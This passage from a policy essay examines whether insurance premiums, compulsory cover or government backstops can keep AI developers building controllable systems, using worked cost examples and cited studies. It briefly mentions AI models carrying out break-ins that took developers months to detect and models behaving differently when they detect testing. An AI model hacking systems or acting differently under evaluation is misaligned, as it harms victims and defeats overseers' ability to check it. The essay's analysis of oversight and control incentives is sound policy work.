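AI also lacks much of the surveillance that vaccines have. Officials can estimate a vaccine's risk because they know roughly how many doses people have received and can compare the medical records of vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. AI regulators have no comparable count of how often agents perform risky tasks, so ten incident reports might come from a thousand dangerous actions or from a billion harmless ones. Developers also miss incidents. Anthropic took seven months to find a break-in by one of its models, whereas the warning about RotaShield came within a year of its licensing, from doctors with no connection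 to the manufacturer.

Even a well-funded AI agency would have a harder job than the FDA. A vaccine stays the same for years after its trial, while a developer may update a model every few weeks and its customers may connect it to new tools. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The CDC could end most use of RotaShield by withdrawing its recommendation, but no regulator could recall a model's weights once they were published.

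Weil's objection to copying the nuclear liability cap without its licensing system also applies to copying the vaccine programme's liability shield without requiring federal approval. Vaccines had needed that approval for about 40 years before Congress shielded their makers from most lawsuits.

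## Can insurance premiums replace the threat of a lawsuit?

An insurer can set its prices according to risk, unlike the vaccine fund, which charges a manufacturer the same tax however safe its vaccine is. Supporters of electronic personhood and liability pools can use this to answer the objection that a shield removes the reason to be careful. If a riskier system costs more to insure, buyers will pay less for it, and its developer will lose money by leaving out safety features. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, makes a similar case for AI insurance in general, comparing it with the fire insurance that rewarded safer building in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia. Dattani and Kvist founded an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

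### From the premium to the developer

Suppose 1,000 businesses use the system in the worked example, and each must insure against the harm the system might do. The total expected harm is $20 million for version C, which has the control features, and $60 million for version U, which doesn't. If premiums equal the expected payouts, each business pays $20,000 to insure C or $60,000 to insure U, so it would pay up to $40,000 more for C. The developer can therefore spend $10 million on control features and earn $40 million more from its customers. This leaves it $30 million better off with C, the same as under strict liability, even though nobody can sue it.

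For insurance premiums to replace the threat of a lawsuit, the insurer has to find out whether the control features exist and work, charge less when they do, and cover the whole loss. The premium also has to fall on the developer, or on someone whose choices affect the developer's revenue.

| Insurance arrangement | Cost of C, with control features | Cost of U | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|
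| Full cover at a fair premium | $30 million | $60 million | C, by $30 million |
| Full cover, but inspectors notice that U lacks controls only one time in four | $30 million | $30 million | Neither |
| Compulsory cover of only $200 million, at a fair premium | $12 million | $6 million | U, by $6 million |
| A flat levy | $10 million plus the levy | The levy | U, by $10 million |

The developer keeps its system controllable only if it bears more than a quarter of the $40 million difference in expected harm. Suppose policies cover half the loss, inspectors notice missing controls half the time, and half the businesses consider the premium when they choose a system. These fractions multiply to an eighth, so the developer bears only $5 million of the difference, and U is cheaper by $5 million.

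The last step may be the least reliable when customers buy the insurance. An insurer may base a firm's general liability premium on its revenue and industry, in which case switching from U to C would not lower the premium. Charging the developer directly avoids this problem.

Low insurance cover is especially harmful when the liability shield applies only to autonomous systems. If the developer of C remained fully liable, while U counted as an electronic person with $200 million of cover, C would cost $30 million and U only $6 million. With full cover at a fair premium, U would cost $60 million, and developers would no longer save money by giving up control.

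Pass-through also has a cost for the public. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance or other cover of their own. If strict liability makes companies insure the same injuries, people pay for cover both in their own premiums and in the price of products. Geistfeld argues that the gain in safety might not justify the extra cost. The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries to customers. It is weaker when an AI agent hacks a company, which may have no insurance for the loss and may never have bought anything from the developer.

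### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, leading defenders of insurers as private regulators, argue in an article for the Cato Institute that government regulators generally have no advantage in information and are not paid for performance, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which liability insurers act like regulators, including risk-based pricing, loss prevention services and research.

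Kenneth Abraham, who helped design the fund for self-driving cars, is sceptical. He and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurance makes customers less careful, and that inspections, deductibles and similar measures mostly undo part of that effect. They doubt that insurers often make accidents rarer than they would be without insurance. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may not benefit, because a competitor can then offer that customer a lower premium.

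*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurers can reduce accidents where companies were already taking too little care. For example, under strict liability without insurance, a developer with $200 million in assets prefers U by $6 million, but compulsory full cover at a fair premium would make it prefer C by $30 million. A developer with $10 billion already prefers C by $30 million, so the same insurance would add nothing to its financial incentive. Replacing a rich developer's liability with insurance can at best preserve that incentive, unless the insurer corrects some other mistake. Trout thinks insurers might, because founders of AI companies tend to be overconfident and are racing each other for customers.

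The closest test of risk-rated insurance against a flat-rate fund comes from underground fuel tanks. Many American states used public funds to clean up leaks, and these funds did not charge more for a dangerous tank. When Michigan ended its programme in the 1990s, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. This is good evidence that premiums can improve safety, but it is much harder for an insurer to find out whether an AI agent will obey an instruction to stop than to learn a tank's age and construction from a form.

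Continuous monitoring might help. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average and became 30% safer still. An AI insurer with access to an agent's logs could offer a similar discount.

American police forces buy liability insurance too. The law professor John Rappaport studied its effects, partly through 29 interviews with people in the insurance industry. Carrier Management (2016) reports that one insurer had sent representatives incognito to bars where police officers drank, to observe the local police culture. Rappaport (2016) concludes that insurers could plausibly replace some government regulation of police violence, but not of the misconduct that leads to wrongful convictions. He bases this distinction on the size of the claims and how long they take to arrive. By the same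 logic, an insurer would have more reason to prevent an AI agent's break-ins, which victims may discover within days, than a flaw that stays hidden for years.

Cyber insurance has a mixed record. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* links insurers' nervousness in the 2010s to the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes the long questionnaires that applicants must complete and the lower premiums for those with good safeguards.

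Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Their research on cyber insurance found that insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information about an attack. This reduces what the customer owes but can make further harm more likely. An AI insurer might likewise prefer a developer with few logs, because victims would struggle to prove carelessness. Trout accepts that this is the worst way for the approach to fail and recommends strict liability, under which there is less to gain from hiding carelessness.

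Insurers may not want to eliminate risk altogether. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue that a single insurer gains in the short term when its customers have fewer accidents, but insurers as a group need risk to stay in business. Trout stresses the short-term gain in a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff for the Institute for Law & AI. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money, and lower risks let it attract more customers with lower premiums.

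Whether insurance reduces harm seems to depend on the kind of accident and the kind of insurer. In the research Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made pollution worse, while insurance against oil spills and tank leaks reduced them. Specialist insurers also do better than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US commercial reactors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. No AI insurer yet has comparable experience.

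### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Many large insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American each asked US state regulators for permission to leave AI claims out of standard corporate policies. Berkley's wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately.

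The trend continued in 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses had not checked whether they were still covered.

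An exclusion leaves a business to pay for accidents itself, so a business with enough money would have a strong reason to prefer C, even though the exclusion does not reward that choice. The danger is greater with small businesses, which might go bankrupt and leave their victims unpaid.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions. They found that insurers explicitly cover some threats and exclude others. Older policies may cover a third group without mentioning AI, and a fourth falls outside conventional private insurance. The price of a policy that doesn't mention AI is unlikely to reflect how controllable a system is, because the insurer may not have known it was covering AI.

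Several start-ups, including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, offer dedicated AI insurance policies or help insurers price them, according to the Institute for Law & AI. AIUC ties its cover to an audit of the customer's agents against a safety standard. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, which had just raised $10 million, plans to go further by monitoring every agent a customer runs, blocking harmful actions and insuring the remaining risk. An insurer that blocks an agent's actions itself would know whether somebody can stop the agent, but it would know less about the underlying model, which only the developer can retrain.

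The available cover is small compared with the possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. If the developer owed no more than $300 million, C would still not be the cheaper version. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

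Anthropic also disclosed that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Contracts like these can partly replace a premium. If a developer promises to pay whatever its customers owe to strangers, it bears the cost of an accident even when the law lets victims sue only the customer. But a legislature cannot rely on customers to demand such a promise, especially if a shield also protects the customers.

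### Why AI risk is hard to price

Insurance works best when customers' accidents are independent. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $2 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year. If the accidents are independent, $40 million will cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw affects every copy, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together. The expected loss is still $20 million a year, but the insurer needs $2 billion to cover the claims if that happens.

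The AI industry is closer to the second case. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, warn that a single model's failure may harm many applications. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise predicts that the dominance of a few model providers will cause correlated losses.

If investors want $5 million a year for every $100 million they put at risk, keeping $2 billion ready adds $100 million to the premium. That charge depends on the size of the worst accident, not its probability, so it is the same for C and U. C remains cheaper by $30 million, but the product must now earn $130 million to be worth releasing. A control feature that limits the size of an accident, such as an off-switch that works on every copy at once, could reduce this charge.

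An insurer can learn little about the risk of rare accidents from a clean record. If C has a 1% chance of an accident each year and U has a 3% chance, C will go ten years without one about 90% of the time, and U about 74% of the time. A clean record would have to last around 113 years to be ten times as likely under C as under U. Developers replace their models within months, so an insurer has to rely on inspections, shutdown tests and near misses.

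Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price the risk of a particular AI company. Trout concedes that this will be hard, but notes that insurers can base premiums on the scale of a company's business and the industry it serves. Such premiums would discourage developers from releasing too many systems, but wouldn't encourage them to keep control of their systems, because C and U would pay the same if they had the same customers.

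An insurer can also refuse to cover a system that lacks certain safeguards. To do this, it needs to know that the safeguards matter, but not exactly how much. If the law required insurance and every insurer refused to cover U, the developer would have to choose C or release nothing. This may be the most realistic way for insurance to protect controllability. Insurers would then act somewhat like private licensing agencies, with the risk that they would set lenient standards to compete for customers, as California's proposed certifiers might.

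Insurers have priced rare disasters well when they knew what to look for. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and coped with Covid-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered business interruption lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Insurers covering terrorism were similarly unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout concludes that naming a new danger is valuable even if nobody can estimate its probability well. The AI break-ins of 2026 have made one danger obvious, but insurers can't charge for kinds of failure they haven't imagined.

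### Compulsory insurance for developers

Weil and colleagues would require insurance for certain uses of AI and link premiums to safety standards. The effect depends heavily on how the law is written, and Trout contrasts two possible laws. The first would require many developers and users to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of accidents. It would let insurers exclude catastrophes, and let a large company buy its policy from a "captive", an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. In the worked example, with no liability beyond the policy, even a perfectly fair premium would leave U $8 million cheaper.

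The law Trout prefers would apply only to the few companies building the most advanced models. They would need at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from a financially strong, non-captive insurer. In the worked example, this insurance would cover the whole loss, so a fair premium would make C cheaper by $30 million.

Insurers may be unwilling to sell such a policy. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the limit. The fair rates in the worked example are 1% for C and 3% for U. Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. By coincidence, a fair premium makes C the cheaper version only above $500 million, so insurers would withdraw just where their prices became useful.

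Trout therefore wants the government to encourage AI developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refuse, the government would threaten to make existing insurers create a joint pool. Like the nuclear pool, a mutual would give its members a reason to inspect each other, though rival developers might not accept inspections. Its members also employ most of the people who understand the technology, but they might agree on standards that suited them all.

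The ban on captive insurers is less clearly necessary for controllability. A rich developer that insures itself still pays for its own accidents, so it has the same reason to choose C as it would under direct liability. But if the law shielded the parent company and let it put only $200 million into the captive, the captive would be another artificial person with too little money to pay for a large accident.

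Compulsory insurance might also encourage developers to make models more autonomous or release them sooner. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that cost-sharing, risk-based prices and direct oversight by insurers would mostly prevent this, but that correlated accidents and changes in the law would remain difficult.

### A government backstop

The government could cover the largest losses if private insurers cannot. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a framework like the Price-Anderson Act's. Allen (2026) makes four proposals in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, including a staged federal backstop and a database of AI incidents. The database would give insurers some of the loss data they lack, so it could help them even if Congress did not adopt the backstop.

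AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* instead takes terrorism insurance as a model. After the 2001 attacks, Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would share their losses from a major attack. The government charges nothing in advance, but it can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies. It also collects data from insurers, which helps both understand the risk.

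Copying this for AI would cause a problem because AI developers can affect the risk far more than most buyers of terrorism insurance can. Suppose private insurers covered the first $500 million of an accident at a fair premium and the government covered the other $1.5 billion for free. C and U would each cost $15 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to keep control. A later surcharge on every policyholder would not help, because the developer would pay little of it. If the government charged a fair price for its share, $15 million for C and $45 million for U, C would again be cheaper by $30 million.

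Trout favours charging by risk, but officials would face the same shortage of data as private insurers, and companies would lobby for lower rates. Catastrophe bonds might reveal a market price for the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that investors in these bonds receive high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would probably demand more interest to cover U than C, if they could tell the two apart. Someone would also have to define the disaster in advance, which is easier for an earthquake than for a new kind of AI failure.

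Insurance is much more reliable when it adds to liability instead of replacing it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy paper, argues that insurance probably will not work without liability. Suppose a flat-rate pool paid the first $200 million of an accident, but the developer remained strictly liable for the other $1.8 billion. The pool would not reward control, but C would still be $26 million cheaper. This holds only if the developer can pay $1.8 billion. A developer with only $200 million would still choose U, so smaller developers would need risk-rated cover for much more of the loss.
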